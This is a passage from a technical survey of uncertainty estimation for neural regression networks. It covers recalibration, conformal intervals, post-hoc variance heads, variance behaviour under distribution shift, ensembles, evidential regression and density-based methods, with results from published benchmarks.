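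Jordahn and colleagues compared conformal intervals with the ordinary Gaussian ones after rescaling. The table shows average test coverage across all 13 targets.

| Intervals | 99% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean-variance form | 98.0% | 95.8% | 93.7% | 89.3% |
| Gaussian, natural form | 98.1% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 89.8% |
| Conformal, one width for all inputs | 99.0% | 94.9% | 89.9% | 80.2% |
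| Conformal, width proportional to σ | 98.9% | 94.7% | 89.7% | 79.5% |

The rescaled Gaussian intervals are too wide at 80% and slightly too narrow at 99%, as heavy-tailed errors would produce. Conformal prediction corrects both problems because it uses quantiles of the observed scores instead of Gaussian quantiles.

At the 90% level, the conformal intervals proportional to σ were 11% wider on average than those with a constant width, but their median width was 14% smaller. Most inputs got a shorter interval, and a minority got a much longer one. The intervals proportional to σ also had better interval scores, with an average rank of 3.71 among the nine methods, compared with 5.08 for the constant width. This suggests that the learned variances, after rescaling, contained useful information about where errors would be large.

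Dheur and Ben Taieb prove that conformal and quantile recalibration are identical for intervals with only an upper limit, if quantile recalibration divides its counts by n + 1 instead of n. This version of quantile recalibration therefore has the same coverage guarantee as conformal recalibration.

### Variance heads fitted after training

The methods so far adjust the variances that a network already has. If these are nearly constant, as for the molecular energies, a better option is to fit a new variance output on held-out data while keeping the mean fixed. This is the second phase of Nix and Weigend's 1994 scheme. Jordahn and colleagues adapted it to deep networks:

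1. Train a network on squared error alone and freeze it.
2. Run the held-out examples through it and save the features from several layers.
3. For each layer, fit a linear output with a softplus link to predict the variance, using the NLL.
4. Predict an equal mixture of the resulting Gaussians, which all have the frozen network's mean.

The mixture's variance is the average of the individual variances. Using several layers avoids the main weakness of a linear output on the last layer, which is that information about the noise may be missing there or hard to extract. Once the features have been saved, fitting all the outputs takes about one hour on a CPU, while training one of the networks takes about 16 hours on a GPU.

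The method keeps the squared-error networks' mean, so the mean's accuracy cannot change. This was an advantage on the internal energy U, where the mean-variance network's average error was about 7% higher. On the polarisability α it was a disadvantage, because the squared-error networks had an average error of 0.077, compared with 0.044 for the mean-variance network.

The mixture had the lowest test NLL on 10 of the 13 targets, even though the other methods had the benefit of rescaling. On U it scored −3.45, while the best of the others scored −2.99. β-NLL did better on the remaining three (α, house prices and the song dataset). Part of the mixture's advantage may come from its heavier tails, which result from mixing Gaussians of different widths.

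The shape also affects coverage. The mixture's 80% intervals contained 88.6% of targets and its 95% intervals 96.8%, so they were too wide. With a single variance output that used all the layers at once, the intervals contained 81.7% and 93.2%. This single output had the best average rank by interval score (2.02, compared with 3.60 for the mixture), but its NLL was less reliable.

On U, the mixture still beat all the rescaled networks with only 200 held-out examples, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, even though it has many weights to fit and rescaling has only one factor. The versions that used a single layer, or all the layers in one output, were much more sensitive to the amount of held-out data. U is a favourable case for the mixture because the rescaled variances were barely better than a constant, so the result doesn't show that 200 examples would be enough where the original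 variances are already informative.

The method is most useful for networks that are too expensive to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues applied it to UMA and AllScAIP, two large models that predict molecular energies and whose training data include 100 million molecules. They used 10,000 held-out and 10,000 test molecules and repeated the experiment on three separate samples.

| Variance | UMA: NLL | UMA: calibration error | AllScAIP: NLL | AllScAIP: calibration error |
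|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value for all molecules | 0.290 | 0.209 | −0.354 | 0.186 |
| One output from all layers | 2.07 | 0.105 | −1.59 | 0.025 |
| Mixture over layers | −1.36 | 0.133 | −1.94 | 0.053 |

The mixture improved both measures on both models, and its variances ranked the molecules well by error. On UMA, the single output from all layers had a worse NLL than a constant variance, and its NLL varied greatly between samples (standard error 1.93). Its calibration error was still lower than the mixture's, which suggests that a few extremely overconfident predictions caused the poor NLL.

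More complicated variance outputs failed more often. For the molecular energy U₀, Jordahn and colleagues replaced the linear output on all layers with a small neural network. The network's NLL was about 6 with weak regularisation and −1.72 at the best setting tried, compared with −3.47 for the mixture. The mixture was much less sensitive to regularisation, though its NLL rose to −0.42 at the strongest setting.

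Some models give access only to their predictions, not their internal features. For these models, *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (Bramlage and Curio, 2025) trains a separate variance network that receives the original input and the frozen model's prediction. Across nine standard tabular datasets, this network had a lower NLL than a group of five networks with Gaussian heads on six and tied on one. It did poorly on the small yacht dataset, where its NLL was 1.17, compared with 0.64 for the group and −2.24 for an earlier method that also uses the model's predictions.

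On a dataset of indoor photographs with measured depths, the separate variance network scored −2.33 and the group scored −1.72. Bramlage and Curio fitted the variance on a tenth of the original training images rather than on held-out images. This worked well in their test, presumably because the depth network had not fitted its training images closely. If a network had fitted them closely, the new variance would collapse as the old one did.

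### Guarantees that are only averages

Every repair assumes that new examples come from the same source as the held-out ones. Even then, the guarantees are averages over inputs.

| Method | What it makes correct | Average over |
|---|---|---|
| One scale factor | The mean squared standardised error | All held-out inputs |
| Isotonic regression on variances | The mean squared error in each step | Held-out inputs with similar predicted variances |
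| Quantile recalibration | The share of targets below each quantile | All inputs |
| Conformal intervals | Coverage at the chosen level | All inputs and choices of held-out data |
| New variance output | Nothing exactly | – |

The guarantees in the first two rows hold exactly on the held-out data and up to sampling error on new data. None of the methods guarantees calibration for a particular kind of input. The earlier bus model, which predicts a variance of 5 for every trip, has a scale factor of 1, so rescaling does not correct its mistake. A new variance output has no guarantee, but it is the only method in the table that could learn different variances for the two routes.

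*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that no method can guarantee 90% coverage at every input, for every possible distribution, unless its intervals have infinite expected length. When inputs vary continuously, the held-out data almost never include the exact input in question, and other examples give no information about the noise there unless we assume that similar inputs have similar noise.

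The conformal procedure can guarantee coverage for each of a few groups chosen in advance. A bus company can run it separately for ring-road and city trips, and the argument about ranks then applies within each group. Each group needs its own held-out trips, and the coverage is still an average over everything that varies within the group, such as weather and time of day.

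## What does the learned variance do on shifted inputs?

Rescaling and the other repairs fit the variance to held-out data from the same source as the training data. On inputs from a different source, the variance depends on how the network extrapolates, so it can grow, stay the same or shrink. In a benchmark of image datasets, the predicted variance was usually too small.

### Three kinds of shift

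In the first kind of shift, the model gets new kinds of input, as when one trained on summer bus trips has to predict a trip in a snowstorm. Researchers call this covariate shift if the distribution of targets for each input stays the same.

In the second kind of shift, the targets lie outside the range the network has learned to predict. For example, a model trained on trips of 10 to 40 minutes might have to predict one that takes 90. The inputs are usually new too.

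In the third kind of shift, the noise changes. Suppose roadworks raise the variance on a familiar route from 4 to 25, and the model's inputs contain no information about roadworks. The network receives the same inputs as before, so it still predicts a variance of 4, and its 90% intervals now contain only 49% of trips. Detecting this change requires new labelled trips, because the inputs alone don't reveal it.

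### No training signal away from the data

The training loss is a sum over training examples, so training adjusts the variance at those inputs and changes it elsewhere only as a side effect of the shared weights. Two networks that make the same predictions on every training example have the same loss, even if, in a snowstorm absent from the training data, one predicts a variance of 0.01 and the other predicts 100.

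Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, ran into this problem with simulated robots. Their networks predicted a robot's next state, often from states it had never visited. There the predicted variance occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded. They fixed this by bending the log variance smoothly towards an upper and a lower bound:

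```
logvar = max_logvar - softplus(max_logvar - logvar)
logvar = min_logvar + softplus(logvar - min_logvar)
```

A small penalty keeps the two bounds close to the extremes reached on the training data. Chua and colleagues report that this helped significantly. But the upper bound also stops the variance from rising above its training range, however large the errors on new inputs are.

The variance can also fail to increase on shifted inputs. Detlefsen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian head to noisy data from the curve x·sin(x), with x between 0 and 10. The mean was almost perfect inside that range and poor outside it, but the variance did not increase outside the range.

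### How a ReLU network extrapolates

For one common type of network, we can derive mathematically, without experiments, how the learned variance behaves far from the data.

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of linear layers and ReLU units is therefore piecewise linear, with a finite number of pieces. If the input moves away from a starting point in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a last piece and stays there. From then on, both raw outputs are linear in the distance t:

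f1 = a1 + b1t, f2 = a2 + b2t.

The slopes depend on the direction, and the training loss never tested them that far out.

If the network outputs μ = f1 and log σ² = f2, the variance is exp(a2 + b2t), which grows exponentially with t if b2 is positive and shrinks exponentially toward zero if b2 is negative. If b2 is 0.5 or −0.5, moving 10 units multiplies or divides the variance by about 148. The mean is linear in t, so if the true function grows at most linearly, the squared error grows at most like t². The variance therefore ends up far too large or far too small. A variance that is too small is much worse, because the NLL then grows exponentially with t, whereas it grows linearly when the variance is too large.

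In natural form with an exponential link, the outputs give

σ² = exp(−f2), μ = f1·exp(−f2).

The factor exp(−f2) also multiplies the mean. If f2 rises with distance, the mean and variance both shrink to zero, so the network becomes certain that the target is zero. If f2 falls, the variance explodes, but so does the mean. The larger variance doesn't compensate, because the mean measured in standard deviations is

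μ/σ = f1·exp(−f2/2),

which also grows exponentially unless f1 is zero. An ordinary target thus ends up many standard deviations from the mean whichever way f2 goes. In the mean-variance form with a log-variance output, this happens only when the variance shrinks.

Take the bus with μ = 3 and σ² = 4 that arrives 5 minutes late, an error of one σ. Suppose an unfamiliar input changes the second raw output by 2 and leaves the first unchanged:

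| Outputs | Variance | Mean | σ | Error for a target of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ and log σ² | rises | 3 | 5.4 | 0.4σ |
| μ and log σ² | falls | 3 | 0.74 | 2.7σ |
| Natural, exponential link | rises | 22.2 | 5.4 | 3.2σ |
| Natural, exponential link | falls | 0.41 | 0.74 | 6.2σ |

With a softplus link, σ² = softplus(f2), the variance grows only linearly as f2 rises. The squared error of the mean can grow like t², so the variance can be too small even while it is growing. When f2 falls, the variance still shrinks exponentially toward zero.

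In the natural form with η2 = −softplus(f2), the variance shrinks like 1/t as f2 rises, and the mean settles at b1/(2b2). When f2 falls, both grow without bound, as with the exponential link. The safeguards in the earlier pseudocode cap the variance at roughly a million, but the mean is then f1 times that cap, so it can still be absurdly large.

These results apply only to inputs far from the data, which can occur with sensor readings and prices but not with the pixel values of an image. Even there, layer normalisation, which rescales each example's features to a standard size, usually makes the outputs level off instead of growing. The collapses and explosions that Chua and colleagues saw fit the derivation for log-variance outputs, since their activation function behaves like a ReLU for large inputs. The experiments below don't test the derivation for natural parameters, because they either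 used the mean-variance form or measured only how the variances rank.

### Drift towards a constant prediction

With the exponential link, the default prediction at raw outputs of zero is a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For standardised targets, this would suit an input the network knows nothing about. (A network that outputs μ and log σ² has the same default.)

However, unfamiliar inputs do not necessarily produce a raw output of zero. That happens only if the weighted features and the bias happen to cancel or are all zero. Training does not teach the network to set its features to zero on unfamiliar inputs, and the features usually grow as an input moves farther out in a fixed direction.

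There is evidence of a similar default for images. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) define the "optimal constant solution" as the best single prediction for a network that has to ignore its input. For the Gaussian NLL, this is the mean and variance of the training targets. They tested eight datasets of images and text, two of them with the Gaussian NLL. On average, the predictions came closer to this constant as the new data became easier to tell from the training data. On rotated digits and noisy photographs, the predicted variance rose as the shift increased.

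Their explanation is that unfamiliar images produce features that match the later layers' weights poorly. The signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate, so the outputs approach a fixed value set by the learned biases rather than zero. In the networks they examined, this value was roughly the best constant prediction.

This is consistent with the exponential extrapolation above, because an input can be unfamiliar in its size or in its pattern. The derivation concerns inputs that grow ever larger, while Kang and colleagues studied inputs with unusual patterns. Their theorem covers a simplified binary classifier and applies only to inputs of length at most 1.

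The drift is only a tendency. It did not occur for adversarial inputs, which are altered to mislead the network, and Kang and colleagues say they can't yet predict when it will occur. They also assume that the targets change little. If the target range changes, the training targets' mean and variance are the wrong prediction, even if they seem a safe one.

### Twelve image datasets

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested prediction intervals on 12 image datasets, each with 6,592 to 20,614 training images. Two had no shift. Four were variants of these two with part of the target range missing from the training data. The other six contained real images, with test sets from new places, patients or conditions.

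They compared ten methods, all built on the same network architecture, ResNet34. Five give an interval for every image:

- conformal prediction with one width for all images
- an ensemble of five ordinary regression networks
- a single network with a Gaussian head
- an ensemble of five such Gaussian networks
- quantile regression, which predicts the two ends of the interval directly.

The other five can also decline to predict.

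Before testing, they adjusted every method on validation images from the same source as the training images. For each method, they moved both ends of every interval by the same amount, so that exactly 90% of the validation targets fell inside. Any loss of coverage on the test set therefore comes from the change of data and not from a variance that was already too small. The table gives the test coverage for three of the methods, averaged over five runs.

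| Dataset | Change between training and test | Conformal, one width | Gaussian | Gaussian ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | none | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| Cells-Tails | trained on 51–150 cells, tested on 1–200 | 55% | 54% | 59% |
| Cells-Gap | the middle of the range is missing | 64% | 66% | 71% |
| ChairAngle | none | 91% | 90% | 91% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | trained on 15–75°, tested on 0–90° | 62% | 62% | 62% |
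| ChairAngle-Gap | 30–60° is missing | 66% | 69% | 73% |
| AssetWealth | satellite images of other African countries | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| VentricularVolume | contracted hearts, then relaxed ones | 60% | 73% | 80% |
| BrainTumourPixels | other scans from the same collection | 89% | 87% | 87% |
| SkinLesionPixels | Austria, then Australia | 71% | 80% | 82% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels | tissue images from other institutions | 84% | 59% | 55% |
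| AerialBuildingPixels | two US cities, then rural Austria | 64% | 70% | 81% |

Without a shift, the coverage of all five standard methods was close to 90%. On the six real datasets, it ranged from 55% to 89%. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply to shifted test data. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 80% or 95% showed much the same pattern.

The intervals did worse on unfamiliar images than the averages for the synthetic datasets suggest. In Cells-Tails, about half the test images have a familiar number of cells. If the intervals still contain 90% of the targets for those images, they contain only about 19% of the targets for the other images with the single Gaussian network and 27% with the ensemble. On ChairAngle-Tails, the same calculation gives about 7% for the single network.

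Drifting to the best constant prediction wouldn't have improved coverage on Cells-Tails. If the training counts are evenly spread, their mean is about 100 and their standard deviation about 29. A 90% Gaussian interval with these values runs from about 53 to 147 cells and contains only 48% of the test counts, fewer than the networks' intervals did.

Gustafsson and colleagues also increased the shift in steps, widening the test range of Cells-Tails from about 38–163 cells to the full 1–200 and gradually filling the gap in the test range of ChairAngle-Gap. Coverage fell at every step for all five methods. Part of the drop occurs because a wider test range contains a larger share of unfamiliar images. On Cells-Tails, that share rises from about a fifth at the first step to half at the last. The drop in coverage is therefore weak evidence that intervals get worse the further an image is from the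 training range.

The brain scans, which came from a random split of one collection, probably had the mildest shift of the real datasets. Coverage on them stayed within a few percentage points of 90%. Coverage was generally worse on datasets where the error of the predicted mean rose more between validation and test data, though the tissue images were the clear exception.

Whether the learned variance improved on a constant width depended on the dataset. On the heart images, the Gaussian network's intervals covered 73% of targets and the constant-width intervals covered 60%, perhaps because the network had learned to predict a larger variance for larger volumes. On the tissue images, the constant-width intervals covered 84% and the Gaussian intervals only 59%, even though the Gaussian intervals had been about 22% wider than the constant-width ones on the validation data. Gustafsson and colleagues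 found no clear explanation for this.

Kang and colleagues later used the skin-lesion images from this benchmark as one of their two Gaussian test cases, and found that their networks' predictions drifted towards the best constant. Gustafsson and colleagues measured 80% coverage for a single Gaussian network on the same images. The two groups trained separate networks, but the results suggest that the variance can drift in the right direction and still be too small.

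Recalibrating on data from the wrong source can make predictions worse. In *Robust Calibration For Improved Weather Prediction Under Distributional Shift*, Gilda, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) trained temperature models on separate climates and tested them in snowy regions at a different time of year. Their networks predicted a mixture of beta distributions instead of a Gaussian. For one model trained on tropical data, recalibration on tropical data raised the test NLL from 3.47 to 4.84, which they attribute to the distance between the two climates. But recalibration also raised the NLL of the model trained on all the available climates, from 2.26 to 2.50, so a distant training climate can't be the only cause.

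### Declining to predict

If a network can't give unfamiliar images a suitable variance, it may still be possible to detect those images and withhold predictions for them. Gustafsson and colleagues tested several rules for doing this, measuring coverage only on the test images that each rule accepted. Each rule scores every image and rejects those with scores above a threshold, which is set so that 95% of the validation images pass.

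The simplest rule uses the learned variance as the score. Another fits a density to the network's internal features of the training images and rejects test images whose features are improbable under that density. The table shows both rules applied to a single Gaussian network. "Kept" is the share of test images that the rule did not reject.

| Dataset | Coverage, all images | Variance rule: kept | Coverage | Density rule: kept | Coverage |
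|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells-Tails | 54% | 69% | 69% | 54% | 89% |
| Cells-Gap | 66% | 97% | 65% | 49% | 89% |
| ChairAngle-Tails | 62% | 92% | 65% | 66% | 90% |
| ChairAngle-Gap | 69% | 98% | 69% | 65% | 91% |
| AssetWealth | 84% | 93% | 85% | 94% | 85% |
| VentricularVolume | 73% | 69% | 75% | 71% | 75% |
| BrainTumourPixels | 87% | 98% | 88% | 97% | 88% |
| SkinLesionPixels | 80% | 78% | 80% | 85% | 82% |
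| HistologyNucleiPixels | 59% | 99.9% | 59% | 91% | 60% |
| AerialBuildingPixels | 70% | 71% | 73% | 65% | 77% |

On Cells-Gap, about half the test images show a number of cells that never occurred in training. The variance rule kept 97% of the test set, slightly more than the 95% it kept on familiar images, so the learned variance did not detect the shift. The network seems to have treated the gap as an ordinary part of the range. The density rule kept 49%, close to the share of familiar images, and coverage rose to 89%.

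The variance rule also kept nearly all the tissue images. Very few of them had a variance as high as the top 5% of the validation images, even though the intervals missed 41% of the targets. Small variances on the new images would help explain why the constant width did better on them.

The density rule worked almost perfectly on the synthetic datasets but did little on the real ones. On the heart images, it rejected 29% of the test set, and coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. The rejected images were hardly more likely than the others to have a target outside the interval, though they may well have been unusual. Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better model of which features are typical. Changing the number of components in the density made no consistent difference.

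A third rule for single networks measures the distance from an image's features to those of its ten nearest training images. It was usually less effective than the density rule, and on the aerial images it lowered coverage from 70% to 65%.

For the Gaussian ensembles, the density rule gave the best coverage overall but also rejected the most images. On the aerial images, it raised coverage from 81% to 85% and kept 69% of the test set. On the heart images, rejecting those with the largest disagreement between the networks' means reduced coverage from 80% to 76%. This can happen because disagreement widens an interval, so rejecting these images leaves the narrower intervals, which are less likely to contain the target.

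### Familiar and unfamiliar molecules

Jordahn and colleagues ran the one test of this kind on the natural form. They applied the networks they had trained on QM9 to 10,000 molecules from another collection, Alchemy, and checked whether the predicted variance alone was enough to distinguish the two collections.

The score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen Alchemy molecule gets a larger variance than a randomly chosen QM9 test molecule. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column gives the score for the mixture of variance outputs, which was fitted on held-out data after training.

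| Target | Mean-variance | Natural | Mixture, fitted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisability α | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| HOMO energy | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| LUMO energy | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| HOMO–LUMO gap | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| ZPVE | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Internal energy U₀ | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Internal energy U | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Enthalpy H | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Free energy G | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
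| Heat capacity | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The natural form's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.97. It beat the mean-variance form on eight of the ten targets, but most of the gaps were small compared with the variation between the three runs. Even a fairly high AUROC can leave many mistakes. When the threshold was set to recognise 95% of one collection, the natural form misclassified 13% of the other for heat capacity, 36% for U and 87% for the HOMO energy.

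The same molecules were therefore easy or hard to recognise depending on which property the network predicted. A variance trained to describe errors in the heat capacity won't necessarily respond to everything that makes a molecule unfamiliar.

The architecture may also have made the task easier. These networks sum a positive contribution from each atom to get a molecule's variance, so a larger molecule tends to get a larger variance even if none of its atoms looks unusual. Jordahn and colleagues showed that within QM9 the variance does not simply rise with the number of atoms, but size could still affect the comparison between the two collections.

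### Detecting a shift versus predicting the right variance

The AUROC, like a selective-prediction curve, depends on the order of the variances but not on their scale, so the scale factor that Jordahn and colleagues fitted on held-out data does not change it. They did not report coverage or NLL on Alchemy, so the variances there could have been much too small, even for heat capacity.

Suppose a bus model's errors have a variance of 4 on ordinary trips and 100 in snow. Three versions of the model have the same mean but predict different variances:

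| Predicted variance: ordinary trips | In snow | AUROC | Coverage of 90% intervals in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 100 | 1 | 90% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 90% |

The first version detects snow perfectly, but its intervals in snow are useless. The third has the right variance in snow but can't detect it at all, and its intervals are five times too wide on ordinary trips.

Similarly, for the internal energy U in QM9, the mixture described the errors on familiar molecules much better than the natural form, whose variances were nearly constant there. But the natural form was better at detecting unfamiliar molecules, with an AUROC of 0.92 against the mixture's 0.71, because even tiny differences in variance are enough if the unfamiliar molecules get the larger variances.

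A detector can still be useful if someone checks the trips or molecules it flags. To turn its warnings into reliable intervals, one also needs to know how large the errors are on the flagged inputs, which requires labelled examples from the new source. The errors may be no larger than before. For example, if buses keep to their timetable in light snow, the variance should stay at 4, and a model that raises it would detect the shift correctly but give intervals that are too wide.

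## Do ensembles and distance-based methods make the variance reliable under shift?

A Gaussian head gets no training signal on unfamiliar inputs, so researchers have looked for other information that could widen its variance there. Two sources are the disagreement between several networks and the distance between a new input and the training data, usually measured in the network's internal features.

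### The variance of an ensemble

Suppose an ensemble has M members, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The usual way to combine their Gaussian heads is an equal mixture, which amounts to picking one member at random and drawing the target from its Gaussian. The mean of the mixture is μ̄, the average of the members' means. Member m has E[y²] = σₘ² + μₘ², and E[y²] for the mixture is the average of these. Subtracting μ̄² gives the variance of the mixture:

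σ² = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)².

The first term is the average predicted variance, which people usually interpret as aleatoric. The second is the variance of the predicted means, which serves as the epistemic estimate, like the extra term from the Laplace approximation.

Suppose five networks predict means of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, each with a variance of 0.25. The average mean is 1.0, and the squared deviations from it average 0.02. The total variance is therefore 0.27, and σ rises only from 0.50 to 0.52.

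The second term measures disagreement, not error. If the true average at this input is f, then

(1/M) Σ (μₘ − f)² = (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)² + (μ̄ − f)².

The ensemble's variance leaves out the last term, which contains any error that all the members share. If f is 2 and the true noise variance is 0.25, the expected squared error of the ensemble's mean is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, but the ensemble still predicts a variance of 0.27.

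Ensemble members are likely to make the same errors under shift because they share training data and usually an architecture. Five models that predict bus journey times, all trained only on summer trips, may all predict the ordinary time in a snowstorm. In the image benchmark by Gustafsson and colleagues, the Gaussian ensemble usually covered more targets than a single network, but it covered fewer than 90% of them on every shifted dataset.

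### Averaging natural parameters removes the disagreement

When the networks output natural parameters, averaging η1 and η2 over the members gives a different distribution from the mixture of their predictions. Suppose one bus model predicts a delay of 2 minutes with variance 1, and another predicts 10 minutes with variance 9. Their natural parameters are (2, −0.5) and (1.11, −0.056), which average to (1.56, −0.28).

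| Combination | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two densities | 6 | 5 + 16 = 21 |
| Average of the natural parameters | 2.8 | 1.8 |

Apart from a constant, the log density is linear in η, so averaging natural parameters averages the log densities. The resulting density is high only where both models give the target a high density, whereas a mixture's density is high where either model does. Averaging η2 averages the precisions, so the combined variance does not depend on the distance between the means. It would still be 1.8 if the second model predicted a delay of 100 minutes. An ensemble of natural heads should therefore convert each member's outputs to a mean and variance before combining them.

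### Evidential regression

Several networks take several times as much computation as one. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) proposed a single network that outputs a distribution over the mean and variance themselves. It has four outputs, γ, ν, α and β, which define a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. In this distribution, σ² is random with average β/(α − 1), and for a given σ² the mean μ is Gaussian with centre γ and variance σ²/ν. The network's three statements are

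- prediction: γ
- aleatoric variance: E[σ²] = β/(α − 1)
- epistemic variance: var[μ] = β/(ν(α − 1)).

In Bayesian statistics, ν is the number of imaginary earlier measurements that the estimate of the mean is based on, so a small ν should mean there is little evidence for that estimate.

The training data contain targets, not means and variances, so the loss has to average over μ and σ². Averaging gives a Student's t distribution centred on γ, with 2α degrees of freedom and squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να). The loss is the negative log of its density plus a penalty, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), which is meant to lower the evidence where errors are large.

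Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, object that this loss cannot determine ν. The t distribution depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν, so many pairs fit every possible target equally well. For α = 2, these three settings give exactly the same t distribution:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
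| 10 | 3.64 | 3.64 | 0.36 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 3.64 | 4 |

The data can determine the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic variances but not how it divides between them. The penalty doesn't identify the correct split either, because a smaller ν reduces the penalty whenever the error is nonzero. Minimising the loss exactly would therefore move ν towards zero and classify nearly all the variance as epistemic, whatever the data were.

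In practice, training ends before that happens. Meinert and colleagues tracked 50 networks as they trained on 1,000 points from y = x³, with noise of standard deviation 3 and x between −4 and 4. Where early errors were large, the penalty pushed ν down quickly, and most of the final differences in ν arose in the first few passes through the data. The epistemic output thus reflects how slowly the network fitted each region. It did grow outside the training range, as in the original experiments. The width of the t distribution was approximately right, but the aleatoric output peaked at about 0.7 instead of the true 3.

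They conclude that the method is a heuristic and that only relative changes in its epistemic output are informative. It might therefore help detect a shift, but there's no reason to expect it to add the right amount of variance. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) adds that the gradient vanishes in a region of high uncertainty, so the network cannot learn from examples there, and proposes another penalty to prevent this.

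### The Natural Posterior Network

*Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) also predicts a distribution over the parameters, but takes the amount of evidence from a separate estimate of how familiar the input is. The method works for any exponential family. Its prior consists of the average sufficient statistics, χ, and the number of imaginary observations behind them, n. For a Gaussian, χ is the pair (E[y], E[y²]).

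For each input, the method works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the input into a short list of features, z.
2. A linear layer predicts χ from z.
3. A normalising flow, a network that represents a flexible probability density, gives the density p(z) of the features.
4. The evidence is n = N·p(z), where N is a fixed total budget.
5. The prediction and a fixed prior are combined in proportion to their evidence:

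χ_post = (n_prior·χ_prior + n·χ)/(n_prior + n).

Because p(z) has to integrate to one, raising the evidence on training features lowers it elsewhere.

Take a prior with mean 10 minutes, variance 100 and n_prior = 1, so that χ_prior = (10, 200). For one trip, the linear layer predicts a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so χ = (3, 13). The updated moments then depend on how familiar the trip looks:

| Evidence n | Mean | Variance |
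|---|---|---|
| 99 | 3.07 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 64.3 |
| 0.01 | 9.93 | 99.5 |

These are the moments of a mixture of the prior and the prediction, so a difference between their means adds variance. The full predictive distribution is a Student's t whose tails get heavier as the evidence falls.

An unfamiliar trip therefore gets the prior as its prediction, so the prior has to be a safe answer. Charpentier and colleagues suggest a wide prior that carries little evidence. A prior only as wide as the spread of the training targets may be too narrow, as on Cells-Tails.

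The features also have to change when the input becomes unfamiliar. An encoder trained to predict summer journey times may discard everything about the weather, and a snowstorm then produces ordinary features with a high density. The method's theorem rules this out only for inputs scaled up without limit. The evidence then approaches zero for almost any input, provided that the encoder uses ReLU units, the density has bounded derivatives and the features on each linear piece are linearly independent functions of the input. The theorem does not cover photographs from another hospital, because their pixel values are in the usual range.

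SNGP and DUE constrain the encoder so that different inputs keep different features, and put a Gaussian process on top. The constraint can make predictions worse. In a weather test in *Density-Regression* (Bui and Liu, 2024), both methods had an RMSE of 0.27 at an unfamiliar station, compared with 0.15 for an ordinary Gaussian head.

### Density-Regression and distance awareness

Bui and Liu keep the Gaussian head and multiply both of its natural parameters by the feature density p(z). The density cancels in the mean, −η1/(2η2), while the variance, −1/(2η2), is divided by it. A bus prediction with mean 3 and variance 4 at a density of 1 would have mean 3 and variance 40 at a density of 0.1. Unlike the Natural Posterior Network, this method needs no prior, but it leaves the predicted mean unchanged however unfamiliar the input is.

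Training has three stages. The first fits the whole network without the density, the second freezes the encoder and fits a normalising flow to its features, and the third refits the output layer with the density included.

Real squared errors need not be inversely proportional to the feature density. In many dimensions, the density also varies widely between ordinary examples. For 64 independent standard Gaussian features, the log density has a standard deviation of √32 ≈ 5.7, which corresponds to a factor of about 290 in the density. The predicted variance will vary just as much unless the output layer offsets this or the density is rescaled.

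Bui and Liu also claim to prove that the method is "distance aware", meaning that its uncertainty rises steadily with the average distance to the training features. The proof assumes one feature with a single Gaussian density and holds the output layer's contribution to the variance fixed. The claim does not hold for every density. Suppose half the training features are near 0 and half are near 10. The average distance is about 5 both at the clusters and at the midpoint, but the density is high at the clusters and almost zero between them. A variance based on density is more sensible here, but it isn't a function of the average distance.

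Their hardest test was depth estimation. They trained on indoor photographs and tested on new indoor photographs, on indoor photographs with adversarial noise and on outdoor driving scenes. Dividing the RMSE by the square root of the mean predicted variance shows roughly how many times too small σ was:

| Method | Indoor | Adversarial noise | Outdoor | Calibration error, outdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
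| Single Gaussian head | 1.1 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 27.3 |
| Evidential regression | 0.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 27.9 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 26.5 |
| Ensemble | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 22.6 |
| Density-Regression | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 20.7 |

Density-Regression had the lowest quantile calibration error outdoors, at 20.7, but this was still about 250 times its error of 0.081 on familiar photographs. Its σ grew, but not nearly enough. Its NLL was 4.47, almost the same as the ensemble's 4.55 and much better than the single head's 11.84.

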